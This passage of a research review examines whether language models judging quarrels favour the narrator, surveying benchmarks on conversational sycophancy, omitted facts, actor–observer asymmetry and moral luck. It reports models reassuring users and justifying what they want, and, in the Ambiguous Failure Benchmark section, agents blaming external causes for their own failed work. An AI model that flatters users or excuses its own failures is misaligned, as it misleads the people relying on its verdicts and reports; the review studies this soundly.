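The seven models were open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They judged the poster less likely to be at fault when they talked with the poster than when they only read the segments. The difference was largest early on, when the segments mostly gave background. In the posts that Reddit had labelled YTA, the evidence against the poster came mainly near the end. By then the larger models had corrected much of their early bias, but a user who stopped after the first comforting reply would not see the correction. The smaller models tended to keep the bias.

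At the final turn, conversation made the models less accurate about posters whom Reddit had blamed and more accurate about those it had cleared. A general shift in the poster's favour would do exactly this, and an average over both groups can hide it, as these invented figures show:

| Condition | Fault probability, posters Reddit blamed | Fault probability, posters Reddit cleared | Average error |
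|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 70% | 30% | 30 points |
| Talking with the poster | 60% | 20% | 30 points |

The average error can stay the same even if every poster gains 10 points from the conversation. In the real data, the average error got clearly worse only for the two largest Qwen models, but the other models may have been affected too.

The same problem also weakens Samanta and colleagues' finding that the poster's style did not significantly change the final verdict. They compared the styles by this average error, so if defending posters had received 10 points less blame in every case, the comparison would not have shown it.

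Style did affect what the models wrote. They argued against the poster's self-blame in 6–20% of turns with conceding posters and at most 5% with the others. In one case where Reddit had blamed the poster, the smallest Llama model answered an apology by telling the poster they had done nothing wrong. When posters defended themselves, the models showed them more sympathy at the other party's expense. With every style, the models moved responsibility from the poster to third parties in 14–19% of turns. General leniency would not lead a model to blame somebody else, so these turns look more like taking the narrator's side. A separate judge found the support for the poster unwarranted by the evidence revealed so far 72% of the time for defending posters, 60% for neutral ones and 56% for conceding ones.

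The experiment can't show which part of the conversation caused the shift. The active condition added both the simulator's rewording and the model's own replies, and a model that has already reassured the poster may give a verdict consistent with that reassurance. Giving the model the same chat messages without its replies would separate the effect of the rewording from the effect of the replies.

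### Spreading the facts over several messages

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) studied more capable models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro). Its 48,000 simulated conversations used 200 dilemmas about what to do, such as whether to expose unethical practices at a resort, rather than about who was to blame for a quarrel. Each dilemma came with one reason for acting and one against, and the simulated user gave both in one message or spread them over two.

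Putting the two reasons in separate messages reversed the recommendation in 10–24% of cases, depending on the model. The second reason then carried more weight, whereas order had no significant effect when both reasons came in the same message. If the same holds for quarrels, Marta's request for secrecy would count for more if Paul mentioned it in his last message than in an earlier one.

Some of the reversals may be random, because the researchers ran each conversation only once and used dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. A slight change can alter the answer to such dilemmas. But chance would not consistently favour the later reason, so the order effect is better established than the reversal rates.

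In some conversations the user also gave an opinion, such as "I think I should" do it. On a scale from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do), this moved the GPT and Gemini models towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, but did not significantly move Claude. Replies in these conversations also more often contained reasoning that justified what the user wanted, especially straight after the user had said so. A user who checked the model's reasons before trusting its advice might therefore find them convincing only because they supported what the user wanted.

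New facts had much more influence than opinions. In the everyday dilemmas, a relevant new consideration moved the models' final advice by as much as 0.66 points on average, about five times the largest average effect of the user's opinion. Irrelevant remarks, such as talk about the weather, had no effect. The comparison somewhat favors the new facts, because another model wrote them specifically to oppose the advice already given. Even so, it suggests that narrators can influence a verdict more through the facts they supply than the opinions they express.

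### How far to discount one side of the story

A good judge should respond to relevant facts, but here the narrator chose which facts to give. A judge who hears only Paul's side should allow for what he may have left out, or ask him about it, but need not assume that he is lying.

Some invented numbers show what a reasonable discount would look like. Suppose that in 40% of quarrels like this one, the sister had asked for secrecy. Suppose also that a brother who had received such a request would leave it out of his account half the time, and that a brother who hadn't would never mention one. Paul's finished account contains no request. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there was one is:

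(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 25%

Paul's silence lowers the probability that Marta asked for secrecy from 40% to 25%. A judge who thinks Paul is 80% likely to be at fault if she asked and 20% likely if she didn't should put the overall probability of fault at 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%.

The judge could also ask, "Did she want you to keep it to yourself?" Suppose that 90% of brothers who had left out a request would admit to it when asked, and that nobody would invent one:

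| What the judge does | Chance of a request | Chance Paul is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the account as complete | 0% | 20% |
| Discounts for possible omissions | 25% | 35% |
| Asks, and Paul says no | 3% | 22% |
| Asks, and Paul says yes | 100% | 80% |

The discount adds 15 points to the probability that Paul was wrong. Asking the question helps more, because either answer leaves the judge much better informed, and it is fairer to Paul if he has nothing to hide. The calculation doesn't depend on why people leave things out. Paul may have forgotten the request or thought it unimportant.

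The discount should also change as the conversation goes on. If Paul has so far said only that his sister won't speak to him, his not mentioning a request is almost no evidence that there wasn't one, because he hasn't reached that part of the story. The judge should still put the chance of a request at about 40%, which makes Paul 44% likely to be at fault. The probability that he is at fault should fall towards 35% as he finishes his account without mentioning a request. The models in *BayesBench* did roughly the reverse, as conversation tilted them furthest towards the poster at the start, when they had the least reason to think they had heard everything.

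A judge can also go wrong by treating a repeated claim as new evidence. In the earlier example about stated intentions, Paul's claim that he was worried about the rent raised the probability that he meant well from 50% to 54%. If he said it in five messages and the judge counted it each time, the probability would reach 70%, although Paul had added no new information. Neither experiment tested this, but the coin-flipping task in *BayesBench* gives some reason for concern. Even when each flip was independent evidence, the larger models often became too confident about the next one.

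A model that detects a narrator's slant may still fail to correct for it. In another *BayesBench* task, simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, yet their judgments of how urgently the patient needed care did not reliably improve. Adding a model's own best guess about the style to its prompt reduced several models' errors.

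A chatbot could do something similar with a quarrel by considering how the narrator might be slanting the account before giving a verdict. This would probably work better for exaggeration than for omission. The models had to choose among four known styles, and every patient's messages were based on the same symptoms. An exaggerated complaint has a recognisable tone, but if Paul never mentions a request, his wording may not reveal that he left it out.

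A perspective swap with fixed facts would also fail to detect that a model doesn't allow for omissions. Suppose a model treats every account as complete. It gives a 20% probability that Paul is at fault after reading his version, which omits the request, and 80% after reading Marta's, which includes it. If a researcher puts the request into both versions, the model answers 80% each time, a narrator gap of 0. The model doesn't favour narrators, but a narrator can still get a favourable verdict by leaving something out.

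*BayesBench* shows that a conversation can favour the narrator even when the facts disclosed stay the same. Because its active and passive conditions used the same facts, it doesn't measure the influence of what the narrator chooses to disclose. In ordinary use, the two effects could add up.

### When the story cannot settle the question

Even a complete and honest account can leave the matter open when the narrator doesn't know what the other person was thinking. *What Did They Mean?* used situations like this, such as a supervisor who has turned cold without explanation. As described earlier, the models went along with the story more often in first-person replies (36%) than in third-person ones (19%).

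The difference is 17 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −4 to +37. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.19, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in five if the framing made no difference. The study is therefore compatible with both a substantial narrator effect and no effect.

Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because the 36 replies in each group came from three models answering the same 12 prompts and so are not independent. One person coded all the replies. The first-person and third-person prompts also described comparable situations, not identical ones. For example, a first-person prompt about a cold supervisor was paired with a third-person prompt about a distant teacher. A few prompts that happened to invite agreement could have produced the whole difference.

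The wider gap in the stories about teachers and students has a *p*-value of about 0.08, and the largest of four such gaps will often look striking by chance. A study would need about 110 independent replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 36% and 19%.

The models seldom left the question open in either framing. Only 9 of the 72 replies did so by the researchers' standard. When a user described a date who had laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting, Gemini's reply described a "strong possibility" that she was interested. A model that settles on one interpretation this readily will have trouble discounting a one-sided account, because it is no longer accounting for what else might have happened.

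The standard was strict, however, and ruled out any recommendation that presupposed one reading of the situation. The researchers counted it as a failure when Gemini told a user to have "a direct, but gentle, conversation" with a friend who hadn't repaid a debt. Gemini did favour one explanation of the friend's behaviour before giving that advice. But the advice seems reasonable for a chatbot that has heard only one side, because talking to the friend could show the user whether the explanation was right.

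## Actors and observers: people, and models given either role

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people generally explain their own conduct by circumstances and other people's by character, a pattern psychologists call the actor–observer asymmetry. For example, a man who hasn't repaid a friend will probably say he is short of money, while the friend will probably say he is careless about what he owes. There is reason to doubt that this asymmetry explains why a model trained on human writing would go easy on narrators, because the asymmetry in people is much weaker than textbooks have suggested and a model that judges Paul's quarrel is not an actor in it.

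### The hypothesis and the evidence in people

Jones and Nisbett gave two main reasons for the difference, knowledge and attention. Paul knows how he has behaved on other occasions and what was on his mind when he told his mother, so he can see what was unusual about that day. Someone who knows only about that one act is more likely to think it typical of him. Paul's attention was also on his sister's rent, while an onlooker's is on Paul, so Paul looks like the cause of what happened. According to EBSCO's *Actor-observer bias*, the two psychologists drew on well-known events and earlier research, including a 1970 study in which people explained actions from one-sentence descriptions.

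If the asymmetry comes from knowledge and attention rather than vanity, it should appear for good deeds as well as bad ones, and we should expect Paul to attribute his own kindnesses to circumstances too.

Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies from 113 articles found that people explained their own conduct by circumstances more than observers did when the event was negative, but less than observers did when it was positive. This suggests that people protect their self-image, which the original explanations for the actor-observer difference do not predict.

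The two patterns largely cancel out. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) reports that the average difference in the meta-analysis was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model and the score. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 a small effect. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results brought the average difference to zero. A handful of supporting studies had been famous for decades, while many that found no difference, or the opposite one, never reached the textbooks.

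A quarrel is a negative event, so the asymmetry may well hold for the people who post on AITA. It was also larger in the 20 studies that let people explain behaviour in their own words (0.32), and larger still in the ten of those that involved people close to each other (0.42). Jones and Nisbett had expected it to be smaller between people who are close, because they know far more about each other than strangers do. But when Malle and colleagues ran six new studies with free explanations, they found no evidence for the classic asymmetry.

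### Reasons and the background to them

Malle and colleagues argue that the contrast between person and situation is the wrong way to sort explanations of behaviour. In their theory, people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, much as they would a physical event. They usually explain intentional behaviour by the person's reasons, the beliefs and desires the person acted on. Sometimes they instead cite the background to those reasons, such as personality, upbringing or culture.

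A reason must be something the person was aware of, and it must make the action look sensible to them. For example, "She thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy" gives a reason for not voting, while "She is lazy" gives only background, because people don't decide not to vote on the grounds that they are lazy.

These invented explanations of why Paul told his mother show how the two schemes differ:

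| Explanation | Malle's theory | Classic scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The rent was due | Reason (a belief) | Situation |
| He thought the rent was due | Reason (the same belief) | Person |
| He wanted to help her | Reason (a desire) | Person |
| He can't keep a secret | Background | Person |
| Everyone in the family talks | Background | Situation |

The first two rows give the same reason in different words, yet the classic scheme puts them in opposite categories. A study that used this scheme could therefore report that actors and observers think differently when their explanations differ only in grammar.

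The theory predicts three other differences between actors and observers. Actors should give more reasons and less background, cite more beliefs relative to desires, and more often leave out "I thought" when they cite a belief. The six studies supported all three predictions. They also gave initial evidence that these differences come from the wish to make a good impression, general knowledge about the person, and having been there at the time.

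The missing "I thought" complicates experiments that rewrite first-person stories in the third person. If Paul writes "I told her because the rent was due", a third-person version could say "because the rent was due" or "because he thought the rent was due". The first presents his belief as a fact, and the second hints that he might have been wrong. A researcher who means to change only the pronoun could therefore make Paul's account more or less believable, and a model's verdict might change for that reason alone.

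### Judging one's own act

People can explain an act by its circumstances without excusing it, so moral judgments need their own experiments. *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 2008) used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Some students at Florida State University read that "you" were standing at the switch, and others read that "John" was.

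Of the 43 students who read the "you" version, 65% said that diverting the trolley was permissible (Experimental Philosophy Blog, 2013). In a similar-sized group that read about John instead, 90% said so. The students were therefore stricter about their own act than about someone else's, the opposite of what we would expect if they were excusing themselves.

With groups this small, the 25-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 42 points. A later, larger study failed to find it. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. On a lenient statistical criterion, laypeople showed all but the difference between judging oneself and judging another. The paper calls this difference "probably a non-effect" in both groups and mentions another failed replication.

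Nadelhoffer and Feltz were interested in what such effects mean for ethics. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had argued that if moral intuitions change with framing, they can't be justified without further argument. An effect that fails to replicate gives that argument little support. It is also weak evidence about quarrels, because a student who imagines standing at a switch has done nothing and has no reputation to defend.

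Real misdeeds are closer to what people bring to a chatbot. Lees, Young and Waytz (2022) collected 135 people's written accounts of something morally questionable they had done, along with each writer's motives and how the writer expected others to see the act. They then showed the accounts to 933 observers. The writers accurately predicted how observers would see them, including how observers would misjudge them.

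Paul may therefore have a fair idea of what other people will think before he asks a chatbot. If it clears him, he could abandon a prediction that was already accurate. Knowing what observers will object to could also help him write an account that answers their objections in advance.

### Why the hypothesis doesn't fit a model judging a user

When Paul asks a chatbot about his quarrel, he is the actor and the model is an observer. According to the actor-observer hypothesis, observers explain an actor's behaviour by his character. A model that had inherited this asymmetry would therefore tend to see Paul as indiscreet and judge him harshly, so leniency towards him would need another explanation.

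A model might adopt Paul's perspective. His account includes what he knew and draws attention to the rent, which is much of what Jones and Nisbett thought made actors see their conduct differently from observers. A reader who takes it in could explain his conduct much as he does. Alternatively, the model might simply defer to him because he is the user.

If a friend pasted in Paul's account and made clear that Paul wrote it, a model that adopts the writer's perspective should still favour Paul, while a model that only defers to the user should not.

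Isley and colleagues found almost no effect on models' verdicts when they rewrote posts in the third person. This is stronger evidence against models deferring to the writer than against their adopting the writer's perspective. The rewritten posts kept the writer's choice of facts and reasons, so a model that had adopted the writer's view of events could be equally lenient to both versions.

### When the model is the one whose work failed

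A model can be the actor when it carries out a task, and researchers can then ask it why the task failed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark for this purpose in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. It contains 200 short records of failed tasks in areas such as coding, translation and customer service. In half of them an AI agent works for a person, and in the other half one agent carries out another's plan.

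GPT-5.1 wrote the records under instructions to leave the cause debatable. In one, an agent asks another to "clean up the code" in a file with many dead imports and unused functions. The second agent removes 12 lines and updates no tests. The request may have been too vague, or the second agent may have been careless not to ask for clarification.

Each model read every record twice. One prompt told it that it had done the work itself, and the other that it was reviewing another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning the agent's own work, and an external one, such as a vague request. Each row of the table covers 100 records:

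| Model | Agent worked for | External as performer, internal as reviewer | Internal as performer, external as reviewer | Internal both times | External both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | A person | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A person | 13 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | A person | 29 | 4 | 51 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | Another agent | 23 | 3 | 42 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Another agent | 31 | 8 | 31 | 30 |
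| Qwen3-4B | Another agent | 29 | 3 | 32 | 36 |

The third column counts the classic asymmetry, and the fourth counts reverse errors. If answers changed at random, the two kinds of change should be about equally common, so reverse errors serve the same purpose here as rejecting both narrators does in Mazur's benchmark.

On tasks for a person, GPT-5.1 had five classic changes and one reverse change. That could easily be chance, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. On tasks for another agent, the split was 23 to 3, and a fair coin would give one at least that uneven less than once in 10,000 times.

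Subtracting the reverse errors gives the net effect of the role. On tasks for another agent, GPT-5.1 found the agent's own work responsible in 45 cases as performer and 65 as reviewer, a difference of 20 points. The difference was 23 points for DeepSeek and 26 for Qwen.

Li and colleagues report that changing roles produced the classic asymmetry in over 20% of cases for most models. Four of their six models passed 20% when tasks for a person and tasks for another agent are combined. Only two did on tasks for a person, while all six did on tasks for another agent.

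They also conclude that more capable models show less of it, citing GPT-5.1's 5%. But that figure comes from the half in which GPT-5.1 held the agent responsible nearly every time, which left little room for a difference. In the other half, GPT-5.1 showed 23%, the same as GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

When a person gave the instructions, the models tended to fault the agent, which Li and colleagues describe as siding with the user. Faulting the agent may also be the right answer, because their instructions for generating these records called for a request that left out something a human would find obvious. Either way, models were least likely to excuse themselves when doing so would have meant faulting a person.

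The benchmark has no neutral role, so the difference could come from models being too lenient on themselves as performers, too severe as reviewers, or both. Some of it probably comes from the reviewer role, since a reviewer's job is to look for mistakes. A third prompt that gave the model no part in the task would show how much each role contributes.

It also contains only failures. Li and colleagues call the asymmetry well established and cite Malle's meta-analysis, but that analysis found an average effect near zero. People do show the asymmetry for failures, so the comparison with humans is fair within that limit. Adding successes would show whether models also assign more credit in the performer role than in the reviewer role.

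More important for moral verdicts, the benchmark measures judgments of cause, not blame. Paul's call to his mother caused the break with Marta whether or not he was wrong to make it. Similarly, an agent could attribute a failure to a vague request and still accept that it should have asked for clarification. The results show that a model's assigned role can change how it explains an event, but they don't show whether the role would also change its moral verdict.

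The term "actor–observer" can also mislead, because researchers use it for quite different designs. In *Talent or Luck?* by Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), the "actor–observer" prompts add a bystander's explanation of someone else's success or failure. The model never plays the actor, so the results do not show whether it would excuse its own actions.

### Training a model to give the same answer in both roles

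Li and colleagues also trained a model to be less affected by its role. They needed tasks where the true cause of a failure was known, so they used questions about financial reports from the FinQA dataset and questions from the Spider dataset, which a model answers by writing a database query. In both, one step retrieves evidence and the next uses it to produce an answer. A failure was external to the agent that wrote the answer if the evidence was missing, and internal if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong.

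GPT-5.1 then wrote two pieces of model reasoning for every question, one as a defensive performer and one as a critical reviewer. In each, it began with a reaction that suited the role, checked that reaction against the evidence, and ended with an attribution. Both pieces had to reach the same conclusion. In one template, the reviewer first calls the answer completely wrong, then finds from the evidence that the agent never received the figures it needed.

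To create ReTAS, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate this reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which has a model produce several answers and makes those with the highest rewards more likely. The model earned rewards for following the format, naming the true cause and answering the original question correctly.

The table shows how often each version named the right cause, and how often it showed the classic asymmetry by giving an external cause only when it was the performer:

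| Version of Qwen3-4B | FinQA: right cause | FinQA: asymmetry | Spider: right cause | Spider: asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roles, no training | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Three-step prompt, no training | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Imitation only | 67.7% | 12.4% | 61.2% | 10.6% |
| No reward for the right cause | 65.5% | 16.8% | 56.3% | 27.2% |
| Full training (ReTAS) | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

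The prompt helped without any training, which suggests that part of the problem was a hasty first reaction. Adding reinforcement learning clearly helped further on FinQA but made almost no difference on Spider. When training left out the reward for naming the right cause, the asymmetry on Spider was worse than before training. A developer who rewards a model only for good final answers could therefore make it more likely to excuse itself.

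The benefit carried over to the ambiguous failures. After training on FinQA alone, the model showed the classic asymmetry in 11 of the 100 records with two agents, down from 29. It also became less inclined to fault the agent when a person had given the instructions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model now follows the evidence instead of favouring the user, but this can't be checked because those records have no correct answer.

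Training removed the model's lean towards excusing itself, but its attribution still changed with its role in 12.4% of FinQA cases and 21.9% of Spider cases. On both datasets, more than half of those changes did not follow the classic actor-observer asymmetry.

The method would be hard to apply to quarrels because it relies mainly on known causes for its training signal, and nobody can look up whether Paul was wrong. A developer could reward a model for giving the same verdict in both roles, but a model that always faulted Paul would also earn that reward.

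### Telling a model to be one of the parties

The closest experiment on actual blame is in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, which told models to imagine being one side of a moral dilemma. It used 131 disputes from AITA in which equal numbers of readers had blamed the author and the other party. The models rated each on a scale from 1 (the author is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are), so a higher score is better for the narrator. The researchers averaged the ratings over 100 invented personas that differed in age, country, politics and other traits:

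| Role given to the model | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted blame away from whichever party they were playing. Each model's ratings differed by about 1.5 points between the two roles, a large shift on a scale that spans only four. A model playing the narrator's opponent still had only the narrator's account, with none of the opponent's own reasons. Extra knowledge therefore can't explain why the opponent received less blame, which leaves the role itself as the explanation.

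The impartial score shows how much of the shift came from each role. GPT-4o moved 0.58 points from its impartial score when it played the narrator and 0.90 when it played the opponent. Llama moved 1.12 points as the narrator and 0.43 as the opponent. The 0.43 should be read with some caution, because reversing the order of the two options moved Llama's impartial average by 0.34 points, compared with only 0.13 for GPT-4o.

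A model that plays a role is also following an instruction. We would expect someone asked to imagine being Paul to argue his side, though they might still blame him when speaking as themselves. The experiment shows that models can readily take a party's perspective when told to, but not that they do so when Paul simply tells his story.

The impartial scores suggest that they may not. Both were slightly below 3, so the models leaned towards blaming the narrator in disputes where readers had split evenly. The prompt stated firmly that the models were not the narrator, and it attributed the story to "an individual", not the user. Without a persona, GPT-4o also scored below 3, at 2.86. Of the four models, only Qwen3-235B blamed the other party more often.

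Taking someone's role doesn't necessarily help a model understand that person's values. In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave models 345 high-stakes dilemmas, such as who should receive a kidney, along with descriptions of people who held different values. The models had to say whether a given person would find an action acceptable. They were significantly less accurate when the question was framed in the first person than when it asked about "Character A".

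To look for a reason, Lee and colleagues measured how far a description could move a model from one value towards another. If 0 means always choosing safety and 1 means always choosing self-esteem, a model that moves from 0.6 to 0.2 after reading about a safety-minded person has covered two-thirds of the available distance. By this measure, descriptions had more effect for most pairs of values when the question was in the third person. The first person had more effect for a few pairs, including safety over self-esteem, perhaps because training had already taught the models to prefer safety.

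A model told to imagine being Paul might therefore argue for him while relying more on its own values than on his. But CLASH measures accuracy about a person's values and does not directly measure leniency.

First-person framing can also change what a model would do. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the failure benchmark, placed models in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. In one scene, an android can get information that could protect people only by shooting another android. The researchers asked seven models to decide first as the android, then as an outside observer, in five versions that ranged from plain text to the original game scene.

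After correction for the number of tests, 13 of the 35 comparisons differed significantly. The observer was more willing to shoot in five of these and less willing in eight. Some of the largest changes were:

| Model | Version of the scene | Shoots as the android | Shoots as an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Text only | 38.1% | 91.5% |
| o3 | Text only | 87.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | Text only | 77.1% | 24.6% |
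| GLM-4.5V | Text and game dialogue | 27.1% | 94.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Text, images and dialogue | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Original game scene | 39.0% | 91.5% |

*ABHBench* attributes the direction of the change to the model, but GLM and Mistral each moved in opposite directions in different versions of the same scene, so neither was consistently stricter or more lenient with itself. GPT-4.1 almost never shot in either role.

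The two prompts also set different tasks, with the android choosing what to do and the observer stating which option it preferred. People can prefer that someone else pull a trigger they would not pull themselves, so some of the change may come from the difference between acting and approving.

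## How people weigh intention against outcome

A judge who accepts that Paul was worried about the rent still has to decide how much that excuses, since his call left his mother in tears and his sister not speaking to him. Psychologists study this kind of decision with short stories that vary what a person intended separately from what happened. The standard example comes from a 2007 study by Liane Young, Fiery Cushman, Marc Hauser and Rebecca Saxe. Grace and a friend are visiting a chemical plant, and Grace puts a white powder in her friend's coffee. The versions of the story differ in whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and in which it actually is.

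The table sets out the four versions as *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* describes them. The ratings come from Gan, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*. They had 27 students in Beijing read 40 stories of this kind, each in all four versions, and rate every act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible):

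| Version | Grace believes the powder is | It is really | Her friend | Average rating for this type of story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless act | Sugar | Sugar | Lives | 5.86 |
| Accident | Sugar | Poison | Dies | 3.48 |
| Failed attempt | Poison | Sugar | Lives | 2.32 |
| Intended harm | Poison | Poison | Dies | 1.29 |

The students judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents, although only the accidents hurt anyone. On average, a harmful intention lowered the rating by 2.9 points and a harmful outcome by 1.7. The outcome mattered more when the intention was innocent (2.4 points) than when it was harmful (1.0), perhaps partly because failed attempts were already near the bottom of the scale.

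### Wrongness, blame and punishment

How much the outcome affects people's moral judgments depends on which question researchers ask. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) used stories with eight settings. In one, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will burn it, and whether it does or the partner happens to let go. Every combination of these three facts was used, giving eight versions of each setting and 64 stories in total. Each participant read eight stories.

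Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the person deserved or how much punishment. The table shows how much of the variation in the stories' average ratings each fact explained:

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

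Belief mattered most for every question, and Cushman gives an example of why it might matter more than desire. Serving a guest a cake that you believe is poisonous is wrong even if you don't want to hurt anyone, but if you only hope the cake is poisonous and don't believe it is, serving it seems harmless.

Outcome explained about seven times as much of the variation in blame as in wrongness. Some participants might have taken "blame" to mean only causing something, as when people blame the rain for a cancelled picnic. But outcome explained a similar share of the variation in punishment, a word that doesn't have this second meaning.

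These percentages describe averages over at least ten people per story, so they don't show how well the three facts would predict one person's verdict. The percentages also depend on the stories; if Jenny's partner had died, for example, outcome might have explained more.

In a further experiment, the partner always got burned, either from Jenny's weld or from another piece of hot metal the partner picked up. Whether Jenny caused the burn explained 56% of the variation in blame. When Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, participants blamed her less if the other piece of metal burned the partner than if the partner was not hurt.

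Cushman explains this odd result with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the actor's state of mind. If another piece of metal caused the burn, the first process leads people to conclude that Jenny didn't cause it, which partly offsets the blame for her intention. The first process doesn't start when nobody gets hurt, so people judge her mainly by her intention.

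Belief mattered more when Jenny caused the burn, but the evidence for this part of the account is thin. The interaction explained only 5% of the variation. It may not generalise, according to *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* (2022), because Cushman's analysis did not fully model the differences among participants and among stories. Later research supports the broader finding that outcome and causation matter especially for blame and punishment, according to *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* (2024).

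The wording of the question can therefore create an apparent difference between models and people. If a researcher asks a model how wrong Jenny's behaviour was and compares its answers with human ratings of blame, the model will seem to give too little weight to the outcome, even if it judges exactly as people do. Wording matters in quarrels too, because Paul's "Was I wrong?" is closer to a question about wrongness, while asking who was at fault for the break with Marta is closer to a question about blame.

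How much weight people give to outcome depends on the story as well as the question. Outcome accounts for about 25% of the variation among Gan and colleagues' four averages, compared with 3% of the variation in Cushman's permissibility ratings. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the variation in Cushman's ratings also includes differences among the settings, but the gap is large.

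One likely reason is that the coffee story changes whether Grace is mistaken as well as how her act turns out. When she believes the powder is sugar, she is mistaken only if it is poison, and a reader may think she should have checked. By contrast, when Jenny doesn't expect the heat to travel, she is equally mistaken whether or not her partner lets go. The coffee story therefore doesn't isolate the outcome effect, which is the difference in blame between two acts that differ only in how they turned out.

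### Judging the lucky and the unlucky side by side

Philosophers call the problem behind the outcome effect "moral luck." Many people seem to think we are responsible only for what we control, yet they also seem to blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) tested whether people still assign more blame for the worse outcome when they see both cases.

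In their main story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, believing he will wait. Anna returns to find her son drowned. Beth finds hers standing where she left him. One group of 196 people read about only one of the mothers, and another group of 95 read about both. The effects in the table are in standard deviations:

| Question | Outcome effect, one mother | Outcome effect, both mothers | Rated both mothers the same |
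|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

A second story, about a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead, gave similar results. Of the 320 people who compared a lucky toymaker with an unlucky one, 83% found them equally blameworthy, but only 55% gave them the same punishment. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* (2023) also found that the outcome affected blame half as much when the same people judged both cases, while punishment still depended on the outcome.

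Kneer and Machery conclude that most people don't believe luck changes blame, so the philosophers' puzzle largely disappears. But the puzzle may concern how people treat those who cause harm, rather than the principle they endorse when they see two cases together. A direct comparison may also encourage participants to look consistent. Kneer and Machery point out that everyday judgments resemble the single-story condition, because we rarely see how else things might have gone. For example, Marta judges Paul after one phone call, without seeing a version of events in which his mother took the news calmly.

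Kneer and Machery's results also conflict with Cushman's, since their participants' judgments of blame resembled judgments of wrongness more than judgments of punishment. Cushman suggested to them that the wording might be responsible. He had asked how much "blame" a person deserved, while they asked how "blameworthy" the person was. Unpublished work by several researchers indicated that judgments of "blame" are more sensitive to outcome. Kneer and Machery's question also differed in asking about blame "for leaving her son alone", which directs attention to the mother's decision and away from the death.

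### How outcome affects judgments of negligence

To find out why people who read only one story judge Anna more harshly, Kneer and Machery asked another 566 people about her state of mind and the risk she took. Readers of the two versions gave similar answers about what she knew and believed. But those who read about the drowning put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for the other group. They also agreed more strongly that she should have believed the risk was high (5.7 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale).

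This suggests that the drowning makes the danger look more obvious, which makes Anna look more negligent. In the toymaker study, the outcome's effect on wrongness and blame was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for such judgments, but a direct effect on punishment remained.

Kneer and Machery attribute the change to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. But an outcome can also be real evidence about risk. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of a drowning was either 1% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely (these numbers are invented). The reader's average estimate is 5.5%. By Bayes' rule, it rises to 9.2% if the boy drowns and falls to 5.3% if he doesn't. Someone who reads both stories knows that the situations were the same, and so has no reason to assign them different risks. The outcome effect should therefore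 shrink in a side-by-side comparison even if the original judgments were reasonable.

But the evidence counts against Anna only if she could have seen the danger. If the drowning revealed a risk that nobody could have noticed beforehand, it would be a reason to fear baths more, but not to blame Anna more.

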